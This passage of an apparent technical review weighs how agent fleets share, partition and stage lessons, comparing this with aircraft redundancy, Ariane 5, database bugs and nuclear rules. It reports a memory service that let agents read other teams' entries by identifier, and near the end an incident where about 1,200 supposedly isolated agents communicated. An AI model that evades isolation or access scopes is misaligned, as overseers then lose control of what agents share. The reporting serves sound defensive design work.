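| Group | Choices that copied a neighbour | Correlation between copying and score | Games in which some member scored 99 or more |
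|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default start | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Conventional search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| People in the 2012 experiment | 54% | 0.69 | Different maps |

The ranges in the last column cover the three difficulty levels. The conventional programs copied about as often as the language-model agents, so frequent copying alone does not explain the agents' lower scores. He and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to copy positions without enough regard to how well they scored. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. An agent that stays beside a neighbour on a peak they have both found also counts as copying, so success can raise the copying rate, just as copying can affect success. The conclusion still fits with *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during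 dynamic resource tracking in humans*, which identifies selectively copying successful people as the main reason groups search well.

Language-model agents also lost more of their variety than people did. By round 15, agents were on average 2 to 3 cells apart, compared with 10 cells for people. The results come from one model with one prompt on an artificial search task, and a different model might spread out without being told to. But the starting point shows that a habit that looks harmless in each agent can do a lot of harm across a fleet.

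### When agents should share lessons

None of these experiments used a lesson store, so applying their results to stores is an inference. The experiments gave every participant the same problem and an exact score, whereas agents in a fleet usually work on different tasks, possibly without anyone knowing how much better another method would have done.

Whether to delay sharing a lesson depends on what kind of lesson it is. If an agent discovers that a program returns five results per page by default, the others gain nothing by rediscovering this, so an operator should check the fact and share it at once. A lesson about how to organise a long piece of work is different, because several methods may succeed and the first one found is unlikely to be the best. For such a lesson, it makes sense to let several agents attempt the work without seeing one another's methods, and to compare the results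 before sharing anything. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which groups whose networks gradually became denser did better than groups with any fixed network, which supports exploring first and sharing later.

Keeping the first attempts separate is not enough if all the agents would make the same attempt. In the study by He and colleagues, the agents chose independently in the first round and still made almost the same choice every time. An operator needs to make the attempts differ, for example by using different models or assigning each agent a different approach. A general request for variety may not work as well as it did on the map, where the agents only had to pick a random point. When Nogueira and colleagues asked models for unconventional programs, the programs failed together nearly as often as before.

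After the first attempts, an operator could release new lessons at intervals instead of after every task. Bernstein and colleagues' interval of three rounds has no special significance for other work, but it is easy to estimate how many failures a delay would allow. Suppose a fleet does 1,000 tasks a day and a good lesson would prevent failures on 2 percent of them. With weekly releases, the lesson waits 3.5 days on average, and 70 avoidable failures occur in that time. That may be acceptable for a lesson about strategy that could keep agents from finding better options, but not for an urgent correction. Periodic releases would also let a model write lessons from many trajectories at once, which did less damage in Zhang and colleagues' puzzles than revising the lessons after each trajectory.

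An operator may also want some agents to work without the store even after a lesson is established. Bernstein and colleagues' reloading trials suggest that private memory can discourage exploration, so giving each agent or group its own store might not solve the problem. If 5 percent of tasks went to agents without lessons, and those agents succeeded 9.5 percentage points less often, as DeepSeek did in IBM's test, the fleet would have about five extra failures per 1,000 tasks. Those tasks would keep producing methods that the store had not influenced, and they would provide the comparison group needed to detect wrong lessons.

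The form of a lesson may matter as much as its timing. An agent given a stored workflow may copy the whole solution, whereas a note about one obstacle can help it improve its own, much as collaboration did in Akçakır and colleagues' simulation. Recording how well each method and its alternatives worked would also help agents copy selectively. IBM's support count records only how many lessons agreed. Favouring common solutions worked well in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation, but there each agent first confirmed that the common solution beat its own. An agent that simply receives the most frequent lessons does not make this comparison.

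Zollman found that two sources of diversity did worse than one, which suggests that an operator who divides the store, delays releases and assigns different methods at the same time might prevent the agents from ever adopting the best method. Hemmatian and colleagues report that groups of language-model agents have worked best in moderately sparse networks, where they are neither all in constant contact nor nearly isolated. An operator could therefore begin by delaying only strategic lessons, and add further restrictions if agents without access to the store keep finding better methods than it contains.

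## Designs that divide a lesson store by customer, task or model family

Dividing a lesson store can permanently keep a lesson from some agents, whereas delaying its release only makes them wait. Existing designs mostly divide the store by customer, by kind of task, or by the model that writes and reads the lessons.

### Division by customer

A company that runs agents for many customers has to keep each customer's agent memories separate. A lesson from one bank's work may include account details or an internal procedure that another bank's agents must not see. This separation mainly protects confidentiality, but it also confines a wrong lesson to the customer whose work produced it.

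In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026), Margalit and colleagues describe and test MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. MemClaw gives every entry one of four scopes, which makes it visible to a single agent, a team, all of one customer's agents, or only agents that meet an explicit policy. A search first finds entries that resemble the query, then drops those the agent may not read and those that newer entries have replaced.

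The service did not always enforce these scopes. The researchers put 24 agents in four teams and planted entries that only certain agents should see. Searches returned these entries in 72 of the 164 cases where they should have been hidden. In a separate test, agents searched 80 times for another team's facts and never found them. When an agent requested an entry by its identifier, however, the service checked only which customer the agent worked for, so the agent could read another team's entries without permission. The developers fixed this the next day, and all 36 repeated attempts failed. Every test ran inside one customer's account, so the results do not show how well MemClaw separates customers.

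MemClaw can store a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as a program, "runs in" and the name of a region. If a later entry gives a different value, the service marks the older one as outdated. This worked in all 90 trials in which the service accepted both entries. In the other 110 trials, a duplicate filter rejected at least one entry, partly because sentences that differ only in the region's name look almost the same. The filter can therefore reject a correction and leave the outdated fact in place.

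Each entry also records its author and the earlier entries it came from. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four entries and could trace every chain back to its start, with the right author at each step. An operator who deletes a wrong lesson could use such records to find the entries derived from it and prevent error reproduction, in which a deleted mistake returns through the trajectories it influenced. In the test, however, the researchers' software supplied every link. If an agent acted on a lesson without recording that it had read it, the chain would have a gap.

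The rest of the team could typically see new entries within about a second, so a wrong lesson can spread long before anyone checks it.

When a lesson store is divided by customer, an agent serving one customer can't use lessons learned from another. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested one user's lessons on another user whose tasks hardly overlapped, and found moderate gains. When the agent could revise the borrowed lessons as it worked, it did about as well as an agent that built its own from scratch. Borrowed lessons may therefore help a new customer mostly at the start, although the comparison covered only one pair of users.

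Customers with separate stores still share the memory service's software, and often the model that writes the lessons. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes one such service, Spark, which can host many isolated stores but uses the same programs to filter, merge and prune the lessons in all of them. A fault in those programs could damage every store at once.

### Division by task

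A lesson that is right for one task can be harmful in another. *STRATA* (2026) reports on an agent that had to find a living thing in a simulated science laboratory. An agent without memory solved the task, but with a memory system called Hermes, the agent scored −100 using one model and −80 using another. Hermes had retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that instructions for handling PDF files that had improved work in one professional role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

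A partition for each job would have prevented the second failure, but a partition for science tasks would not have prevented the first, because both the lesson and the task would have been in it. *STRATA* instead links lessons that have opposite goals, so an agent that retrieves the wrong lesson also sees a warning and the right lesson. These links raised the score on the science tasks from 78.7 to 96.7.

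Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested coding agents on six benchmarks, each time using only lessons from the other five. GPT-5-mini solved an average of 56.0 percent of tasks within three tries, up from 52.3 percent without lessons. Most of the benefit came from general habits, such as inspecting code before editing it and testing the result. Borrowed algorithms accounted for only 5.5 percent of the gains. Larger pools of lessons helped more, so dividing a store into small partitions would give up some of this benefit.

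Trajectories were less useful on unfamiliar work. They raised GPT-5-mini's average by only 1.1 points and lowered its score on two of the six benchmarks, because agents sometimes copied commands that did not fit the new task. In the experiments where trajectories beat lessons, the new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) found that, across eleven models, instructions for part of a task could help with other tasks, while instructions for a whole task did harm. An operator could therefore keep trajectories and complete procedures within a partition, and share only general lessons and short steps between partitions.

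Lessons in different task partitions often depend on the same tools, so when a supplier changes a tool, lessons in many partitions can become wrong at once. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience came from an earlier version of a tool. In every memory design, out-of-date experience lost much of the benefit of valid experience, and 60 to 73 percent of the agents' memory files recorded the old usage. If each lesson were labelled with the tool version it depends on, an operator could withdraw all the affected lessons together.

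### Division by model family

If Claude agents read only lessons written by Claude, and GPT agents read only lessons written by GPT, neither family can pick up the other's bad habits through the store. This separation is most useful when one family checks the other's work.

Dividing a store by model family loses more when lessons work well for models that did not write them. The table gives success rates, in percent, on Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks, Kim and colleagues' coding tasks, and the mathematics and short programs in Chang, Wu and colleagues' *MemCollab* (2026).

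| Reader | No lessons | Its own lessons | Another model's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, banking | 6.4 | 23.7 | 28.9 (from Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, banking | 24.8 | 49.5 | 31.4 (from Mistral Large) |
| GPT-5-mini, coding | 51.5 | 54.3 | 51.8 (from DeepSeek V3.2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding | 48.6 | 51.1 | 50.1 (from GPT-5-mini) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and programs | 57.1 | 59.8 | 55.0 (from Qwen2.5-32B) |
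| Llama-3-8B, mathematics and programs | 41.7 | 45.6 | 36.3 (from Qwen2.5-32B) |

In the banking test, agents attempted the same 97 customer problems four times. After each failure they received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a lesson. The figures for agents using their own lessons come from the fourth attempt, when the stores were nearly full. Each model then read the other's finished store. Claude had learned to solve 49 problems that Mistral never solved without memory, while Mistral had learned only seven that Claude never solved. On those problems, each model succeeded in about 31 percent of attempts when using the other's lessons. Mistral gained more mainly because Claude's store contained more that it could learn from. Dividing the lessons by model family would have kept Mistral from using the better store.

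In the last two rows, models did worse with another model's lessons than with none. Chang and colleagues attribute this to lessons that mix useful knowledge with the habits and shortcuts of the model that wrote them. But Qwen2.5-7B did worse with lessons from a larger model in its own family, so dividing the store by model family would not have kept those lessons out.

Other tests of sharing skills between models also gave mixed results. *SkillGen* (2026) made 120 such comparisons, and using another model's skill lowered performance in 30 percent of them and raised it by more than five points in 42 percent. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised six other models' pass rates by about 35 to 44 points, although GPT-5.2 scored another 4.8 points higher with skills it wrote itself. *OpenSkill* (2026) had the same Opus model write skills using three methods. Skills from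 two of the methods helped weaker models, but skills from the third made them perform worse than they did with no skills. The method a model uses to write its lessons can therefore matter as much as its model family.

Separate stores also prevent models from learning from their combined experience. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills drawn from several models' trajectories gave 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 percent for skills drawn from a single model's trajectories.

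#### Facts in a fixed format

Some kinds of entry can be shared between model families more safely than others. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models store 48 invented histories and answer questions about them. Qwen answered 47.2 percent correctly from its own free-form notes but only 33.9 percent from Llama's. Llama improved from 37.6 to 47.5 percent when it read Qwen's notes instead of its own. Most errors occurred because the writer had left facts out. When both models filled in a fixed format of subject, relation and value, changing the writer altered accuracy by at most 0.11 points. The format suited these questions unusually well, and advice about how to work would be harder to fit into it. An operator could still use it to share facts such as a program's page limit, while keeping free-form advice within a model family.

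A model may also leave a step out of the lessons it writes because it already takes that step without being told. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes by GPT-6 Astra helped other models control a robot, but they left out the instruction to close the gripper fully on an object because Astra always did so anyway.

#### One store with labels

Chang and colleagues keep a single store and use labels to control what each model reads. Several models attempt the same task, and a summarising model compares a successful attempt with the others. It writes rules about what to do and what to avoid, and labels them with the type of task and the two models compared. An agent receives only the rules that match its type of task and come from a comparison involving its own model. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.6 percent and Llama-3-8B reached 53.9 percent, well above their results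 with their own lessons. However, the method needs training tasks with known answers, and one summarising model writes all the rules, so its mistakes can reach every model family.

Two model families with separate stores and writers can also make the same mistake independently, because their models still share many errors and may use the same faulty tools.

### Local memory and a central store

CoMIC, a design by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), combines local and central memory. Small models run on servers near their users, and a more capable model runs in the cloud. Each local agent breaks its task into subgoals, keeps a detailed record of the current one and usually summarises the rest. It uploads the record of each finished subgoal. The cloud model, called the critic, evaluates the record, writes advice and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1.

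The system subtracts 0.1 from the critic's rating if the record is too short to be good evidence, and another 0.1 if the critic needed a second attempt. It then admits records from strong agents at 0.60 or above and from weak agents at 0.75 or above. For example, a short record that the critic rates 0.80 on the first attempt scores 0.70, which is enough for a strong agent's record but not for a weak one's. Agents receive advice for the same subgoal or, if there is none, for the same task. They can ignore advice that conflicts with what they observe.

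The researchers tested the older model Mistral-7b on five sets of long tasks. With only local memory, it completed 3.0 percent of tasks and 12.4 percent of subgoals. With a central store fed only by weak agents, it completed 6.5 percent of tasks and 16.0 percent of subgoals. When a stronger GPT-4 Turbo agent also contributed, the figures rose to 7.5 and 17.8 percent. Nearly all of this improvement came from ten block-stacking problems. On three of the other four sets, sharing among weak agents lowered the share of subgoals it completed.

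CoMIC's local memory covers only the current task, so every lasting lesson passes through the central critic. Its agents therefore share one store with a stricter admission rule, and a mistake the critic approves can still reach all of them. To limit that risk, an operator would also need lasting local stores, where agents could try a lesson before it reached everyone through the central store.

### Ten stores instead of one

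Suppose that 1,000 agents read one store, which has a 2 percent chance each month of admitting a harmful lesson that affects all of them. The expected number of agents affected is 20 a month, and it stays at 20 if the agents are divided among ten independent stores with the same error rate. The chance of at least one incident in a month rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent, but the chance that all ten stores fail in the same month is negligible.

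Now suppose that one model writes the lessons for all ten stores, and that there is an additional 0.5 percent chance each month that it puts a harmful lesson in every one. The expected number of affected agents becomes

0.005 × 1,000 + 0.995 × 20 = 24.9.

Smaller stores may also admit more mistakes, because each lesson has fewer trajectories to support or contradict it. No experiment has measured the size of this effect. If it doubled each store's own error rate to 4 percent, the expected number would rise to 44.8.

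| Arrangement | Expected agents affected per month | Chance of some incident | Chance that all 1,000 are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent stores | 20 | 18% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| One store, with the writer's 0.5% risk | 24.9 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Ten stores, with the writer's 0.5% risk | 24.9 | 19% | 0.5% |
| Ten stores, with the writer's risk and doubled error rates | 44.8 | 34% | 0.5% |

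With a shared writer, division reduces total failures from about one every three years to one every 17. More partitions cannot reduce them further. The doubled error rate hardly affects this figure, but it makes small incidents much more common. If the harm from separate incidents adds up, the ten stores in the last row are better than one store only when losing all 1,000 agents at once is more than 20 times as bad as losing 100. With the original error rate, the threshold is ten times.

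The table does not count the good lessons that division keeps from some agents. Twenty agents are 2 percent of the fleet, so harmful lessons can lower the fleet's success rate for the month by at most two percentage points, even if the affected agents fail every task. Division could easily reduce it by as much by limiting the spread of good lessons. On three of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, a method that pooled lessons from other kinds of coding work scored 2.9 points higher than one that used only lessons from the same benchmark, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

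### Cells in cloud computing

Cloud engineers also divide systems to limit the damage from a failure. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, part of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide, compares the parts, called cells, to the watertight compartments that keep a damaged ship from flooding completely. Each cell is a separate copy of the service that handles some of the requests and shares no stored data with the others, according to the AWS guidelines reproduced in Cloudaware's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact*. If ten cells divide 100 requests equally, the failure of one cell affects ten requests.

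Cells, like the partitions of a lesson store, still share a component, because AWS puts a routing layer in front of them to send each request to the right one. A fault in that layer could affect every cell, much as a fault in the lesson-writing model could affect every partition. Safety engineers try to avoid sharing resources between redundant parts for this reason.

Isolation is a greater drawback for lesson stores, however, because a lesson about a tool may be useful in every partition. Cells lose little by keeping order histories apart, since one shopper's history is of no use in handling another shopper's order. Cells also run the same software, so isolation alone does not protect them from a bug they all share. Engineers reduce that risk by changing only part of the system at a time.

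### Staged release

AWS avoids changing more than one Availability Zone (an isolated group of data centres) in the same region at the same time, and calls this one of its most important release rules. It also warns against releasing a change before faults in the previous one have had time to appear. Slack, the workplace messaging company, uses a system that can automatically stop a release or restore the previous version when measurements of a service's health get worse.

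An operator could release lessons from one partition to the rest in a similar way:

1. Agents in one partition use a new lesson while others do similar tasks without it.
2. The operator compares the two groups' results, looking especially at tasks where agents retrieved the lesson.
3. If the lesson helps, the operator removes any confidential details and tries it in a second partition with different tasks or models.
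4. If it helps there too, the operator releases it to the remaining partitions, and keeps a record of which agents retrieve it in case it has to be withdrawn.

The third step is necessary because the tests with different job roles and models showed that success in one partition does not guarantee success in another. Goyal and Ray recommend testing each pairing of writer and reader separately, since an average can hide a large loss in one direction.

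Suppose that the fleet as a whole has a 2 percent chance each month of producing a harmful lesson, and that a trial among 100 agents catches four out of five such lessons. The expected number of affected agents is then

0.02 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 5.6,

compared with 20 if every lesson goes to everyone immediately. The chance that all 1,000 agents are affected falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and good lessons still reach the whole fleet after a delay. The delay may even help by giving other partitions time to find a better method.

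A trial can catch only mistakes that cause failures while it lasts. If a lesson applies to 1 task in 1,000, the agents must do about 3,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one it applies to. For 100 agents that each do ten tasks a day, this takes three days. If the lesson applies to only 1 task in 100,000, it takes about ten months, and a single failure may not be enough to show that the lesson caused it. For lessons about rare situations, the operator would do better to create test cases than to wait for those situations to occur.

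Staging can also reduce the risk from a shared writer, because the trial measures how a lesson affects agents' results instead of relying on the writer's judgment. This works only if the writer cannot add the same lesson to every partition at once. An operator who replaces the lesson-writing model should therefore change it in one partition first and check the lessons it produces there before using it in the others.

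## The record of diversity in working systems

Aircraft makers have put deliberately different computers on the same aircraft since the 1980s, because an aircraft in flight can't go back to an earlier software release when a change causes trouble, as a cloud service can. Their experience, together with bug reports for widely used software, shows how diversity performs outside experiments.

### Aircraft and the Space Shuttle

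In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces. Airbus has used two types of computer for this since the A320 entered service in 1988. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, is the manufacturer's own account of the design. The primary computers handle elaborate functions, such as keeping the aircraft from stalling, while the secondary computers run simpler and therefore more robust software. Every computer has one channel that sends commands and another, with different software, that checks them. If the channels' results differ too much, the computer shuts itself off and another takes over. On an A340-600, any one of four computers can control the aircraft's pitch on its own.

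The Space Shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, carried five computers of the same model. During launch and landing, four ran flight software written by IBM, and the fifth ran a simpler backup program written by Rockwell.

The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, relies more on different hardware. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in computing, electrical power, hydraulics and communications. Each of the three primary flight computers contains three different processors. Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled in an online discussion that Boeing had compiled the same source code with three compilers. Using different compilers and processors protects against a fault in one of them, such as the division error found in Intel's Pentium chips in 1994, but not against a mistake in the source code.

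| System | What differs | What stays common |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Processors, functional specifications, software and code-generating tools | Sensors and the manufacturer's methods; computers of one type are copies |
| Space Shuttle | Authors and scope of the primary and backup software | Computer model, programming language and sensors |
| Boeing 777 | Processors and compilers | Source code, requirements and sensors |

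Boeing at first set up separate programming teams. Its engineers later wrote that the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent, so the company went back to a single program. Even then, the main flight-control software arrived 11 months late, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995).

Airbus had a similar problem with hardware. As the number of electronics suppliers shrank, two teams that chose their components independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. The teams now agree to use different components. An operator who wants diverse agents may also have to coordinate the choice of models, since teams that choose independently may all pick the most popular one.

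Bishop notes that industry has mostly used diverse software where outputs are easy to compare or need no comparison. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors have two different computer systems, each with its own shutdown mechanism, so no voter has to compare their outputs. Comparison is harder when several answers are right. If two trains approach a junction, one program may stop the first train and another the second. Either choice is safe, but a voter that takes each signal from a different program could let both trains through. Agents that plan work or write code also often face tasks with several right answers.

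#### What has gone wrong

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which an Airbus aircraft lost all its computers of one type while the other type kept working. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both of the more elaborate computers stopped as the temperature rose. One batch of these computers contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, a fault in a single component temporarily locked up all three primary computers. These cases are good evidence for using different types of computer, but both failures began in hardware, so they are little help in estimating how often different software has prevented a failure.

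Diversity did not prevent an accident on a Qantas A330 in October 2008. One of three air data units sent brief false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The primary computers' software filtered out most such spikes, but not those about 1.2 seconds apart. The software twice pushed the nose down, and more than 100 people were injured. All three primary computers used the same filtering method. The secondary computers take over when a primary computer fails, so they do not help if the system accepts a wrong command as valid.

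The 777 had a comparable incident in August 2005, when a Malaysia Airlines flight suddenly climbed and lost speed near Perth. Software in the aircraft's motion-sensing unit had used readings from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The pilots landed safely. Compiling the flight computers' code in three ways did not help, because all the computers received false data from the same unit.

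No Shuttle crew switched to the backup software in 135 missions, so nobody knows how well it would have worked in an emergency. Adding a different system also added a connection that could fail, and this delayed the first launch, in April 1981. Shortly before lift-off, the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. Engineers traced this to a timing error that had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring each time the primary system started.

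### What a good safety record can show

By the mid-2000s, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. The design target for catastrophic failures was 1 per billion flight hours. Suppose that no such failure occurred in the 40 million hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT).

| Actual rate of catastrophic failure | Expected failures in 40 million hours | Chance of a clean record |
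|---|---|---|
| On target, 1 per billion hours | 0.04 | 96% |
| Ten times worse | 0.4 | 67% |
| A hundred times worse | 4 | 2% |

A clean record over 40 million hours would be strong evidence that a system is not a hundred times worse than the target, but it could barely distinguish a system on target from one ten times worse. If diversity made the controls ten times safer, that record would probably be too short to show it.

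Even a much longer safety record would not prove that diversity caused it. Airbus also tests its software heavily, separates components physically and monitors them in flight. The 777 has flown for three decades with a single source program, and investigators have attributed no accident to a fault shared by its flight computers. The Apollo command and lunar modules each had a single guidance computer of a deliberately simple design. Those computers had no recorded permanent failures in more than 100,000 hours of operation.

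A fair test would need two fleets that differed only in the diversity of their computers, and no airline has flown such fleets. The published cases are also a selection, because manufacturers know of near misses that outsiders do not, and Airbus itself reported the two successes on the A320 and A340. Operators of AI agents can test diversity more easily, because agents fail often enough that comparing groups of similar agents with groups of diverse ones can give results in weeks.

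### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It had two units for measuring its position and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, sets out the inquiry board's findings:

1. Software in the standby unit tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large.
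2. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
3. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and broke apart.

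The software had worked on Ariane 4 and was reused almost unchanged, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The calculation that failed was needed only to align the unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement for handling interrupted countdowns, which engineers had used once, in 1989. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, wrongly reasoning that the one that caused the failure would stay within range.

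The board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense when one unit breaks by chance, but here it switched off two healthy units. The benefit of a different backup would have depended on how it differed.

| Difference in the backup unit | Would it have saved the flight? |
|---|---|
| Another processor or compiler, with the same source code | Probably not, unless it happened to let the oversized value pass without an error |
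| Software by another team from the same specification | Possibly, if that team had protected the variable or stored it in a larger format |
| Simpler software with no alignment calculation after lift-off | Yes, because the calculation that failed would not have been running |
| A different way of measuring the rocket's motion | Probably, if it shared neither the calculation nor the assumption about speed |

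These are inferences from the board's account. The second case is uncertain because the specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, so another team would have had no better information about how large the value could get. Several project partners had also agreed to leave the variable unprotected, so the mistake was not one programmer's oversight.

Cheaper measures than diversity would have prevented the failure. A ground test with simulated signals for Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the error, but the project had decided in 1992 to leave the real units out of its full flight simulations. The board recommended such tests and said sensors should keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping. It also asked for backup capabilities that take software failures into account, but did not specifically call for a second, separately written program.

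Ariane 4's alignment rule was right for Ariane 4 but became harmful when conditions changed, just as a stored lesson about a tool can become harmful when the tool changes.

### Bugs in database servers

Bug reports for commercial products provide better data than accidents because they are far more numerous. In *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) collected 181 bug reports for four database servers: Interbase, PostgreSQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. They took the commands that triggered each bug, translated them for the other servers and ran them wherever possible.

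No bug had been reported in more than one product, but when the researchers ran the commands, 12 bugs caused failures in two products, and none affected three. Another 70 bugs could not be tested on a second product because of the features they involved, so the 12 shared bugs were about 11 percent of the 111 that could be tested. In four of the 12 cases, both products gave the same wrong result without an error message, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the problem. A second study of 92 reports for newer releases found five shared failures, and comparing outputs could have detected each of them on at least some inputs.

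PostgreSQL and Firebird, Interbase's open-source successor, shared one bug in how they enforced a rule that no two rows in a table may contain the same values. Both checked the rule after each row changed instead of at the end of the command. They therefore rejected a command that changed every row if it created a temporary duplicate, even when the finished table would have had none. In every variation the researchers tried, either both products failed or neither did. Products developed separately can thus contain the same mistaken shortcut, as the Launch Interceptor programs did.

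Such cases were much rarer between products than between releases of one product. The first four rows below combine both studies, and the last two rows use only the first study.

| Pair | Bugs that made at least one fail | Bugs that made both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interbase 6.0 and Firebird 1.0 | 84 | 57 |
| PostgreSQL 7.0 and 7.2 | 93 | 35 |
| Interbase 6.0 and PostgreSQL 7.0 | 77 | 1 |
| Firebird 1.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 65 | 2 |
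| PostgreSQL 7.0 and SQL Server 7 | 48 | 7 |
| Interbase 6.0 and Oracle 8.0.5 | 32 | 0 |

Successive releases of the same product shared 38 to 68 percent of these bugs, while different products shared at most 15 percent. By the same measure, the leading language models that Hossain and colleagues compared shared about 43 percent of their errors, which is closer to the overlap between releases than between products. The comparison is rough because the database figures count each bug once, however often it causes failures, while the model figures count every wrong answer.

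In the first study, between 44 and 66 percent of each product's reproducible bugs caused failures with no crash, error message or obvious delay. Standard backup arrangements for databases are designed for servers that stop or report an error when they fail, so they would pass on the wrong results from these bugs. Comparing the outputs of two different products would have detected at least 95 percent of the failures for each of the six possible pairs. With only two products, though, the comparison often doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

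Identical copies still have some value. Gashi and colleagues cite field data from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran pairs of identical processes. The pairs survived 82 percent of reported software failures in the operating system. Many software failures depend on timing or other temporary conditions that the second copy may not encounter. Both processes failed in the other 18 percent, and different software could have prevented an outage only in those cases.

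Bug reports don't record how often each bug causes a failure, so they can't show how much more reliable a pair of products would be in use. They also probably undercount silent errors, which diversity is best at catching, because users report crashes more readily. A drawback of diversity is that an application running on two database products has to avoid or translate features that only one of them offers.

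### Vulnerabilities in operating systems

*Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) is a larger study of vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker can exploit. It covers 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, using US National Vulnerability Database records from 1994 to 2011.

| Pair | Vulnerabilities in each | Vulnerabilities in both |
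|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat, both Linux | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD, both from the BSD family | 153 and 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 153 and 213 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 |

Common ancestry explains much of the pattern, since systems in one family reuse code. Removing unnecessary software reduced the overlap. Nine of the 55 possible pairs had no vulnerability in common, and that rose to 18 when the researchers left out applications and counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. Of those flaws, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more.

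Three of those seven were in the handling of TCP, a protocol for exchanging data reliably between computers. Another was in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Garcia and colleagues attribute it to BIND, a program that many systems use for this. But Microsoft's separately written software had the same weakness, because the protocol made replies too easy to forge. A flaw in any shared specification affects every system that follows it.

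The counts may be too low, because Garcia and colleagues relied on the list of affected products in each record and did not test the others. For the first set of database bugs, the same method would have found no overlap, but running the commands revealed 12 cases. The counts may also be too high, since a record may list a system that nobody checked. Garcia and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,356 US security notices in which 21 percent of the vulnerabilities affected more than one vendor. That analysis covered applications and other products as well as operating systems, so the two results do not contradict each other.

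A few shared vulnerabilities can matter more than a few shared bugs, because an attacker can search for a flaw that several systems share and use it against all of them at once. An ordinary bug causes a joint failure only when the right input happens to arrive. The records describe products as supplied and don't cover how well an operator keeps running systems apart. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated during a July 2026 incident, so operators need to check separation while agents are running.

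## How much credit safety regulators give to software diversity

Regulators must decide whether to license systems that rely on diverse software, although no flight record or collection of bug reports shows how much safety the diversity adds. Nuclear regulators have had to be specific because one design error could disable every channel of a reactor's protection system. Their rules cover when a developer may rule out a common-cause failure and how low a failure probability the developer may claim.

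These rules were written for fairly simple programs, such as one that shuts down a reactor when its temperature passes a limit, and not for fleets of AI agents. But they turn uncertain evidence about diversity into definite conditions that an operator can check a pair of agents against.

### Ruling out a common-cause failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. Its staff review digital control and protection equipment using the criteria in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision. A company may depart from these criteria, but it has to explain how its alternative meets the regulations.

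The guidance covers common-cause failures that come from hidden design defects. Such a defect may stop all the redundant equipment from acting when the plant needs it, or make all of it act when it should not. The NRC holds that ordinary design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are. A company therefore has to rule them out, limit their effects or show that they add little risk.

One way to rule out a common-cause failure is to build diversity into the digital system itself. Reviewers accept this if the design meets five conditions:

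1. Each diverse part can perform the safety function alone, and the parts differ enough to deal with unwanted actions as well as failures to act.
2. The parts do not rely on common components and are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failures.
3. The parts share no resource, such as a power supply, memory or communications module, whose failure could stop the safety function or leave the plant in a state that nobody could reasonably bring under control. They also share no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect all of them.
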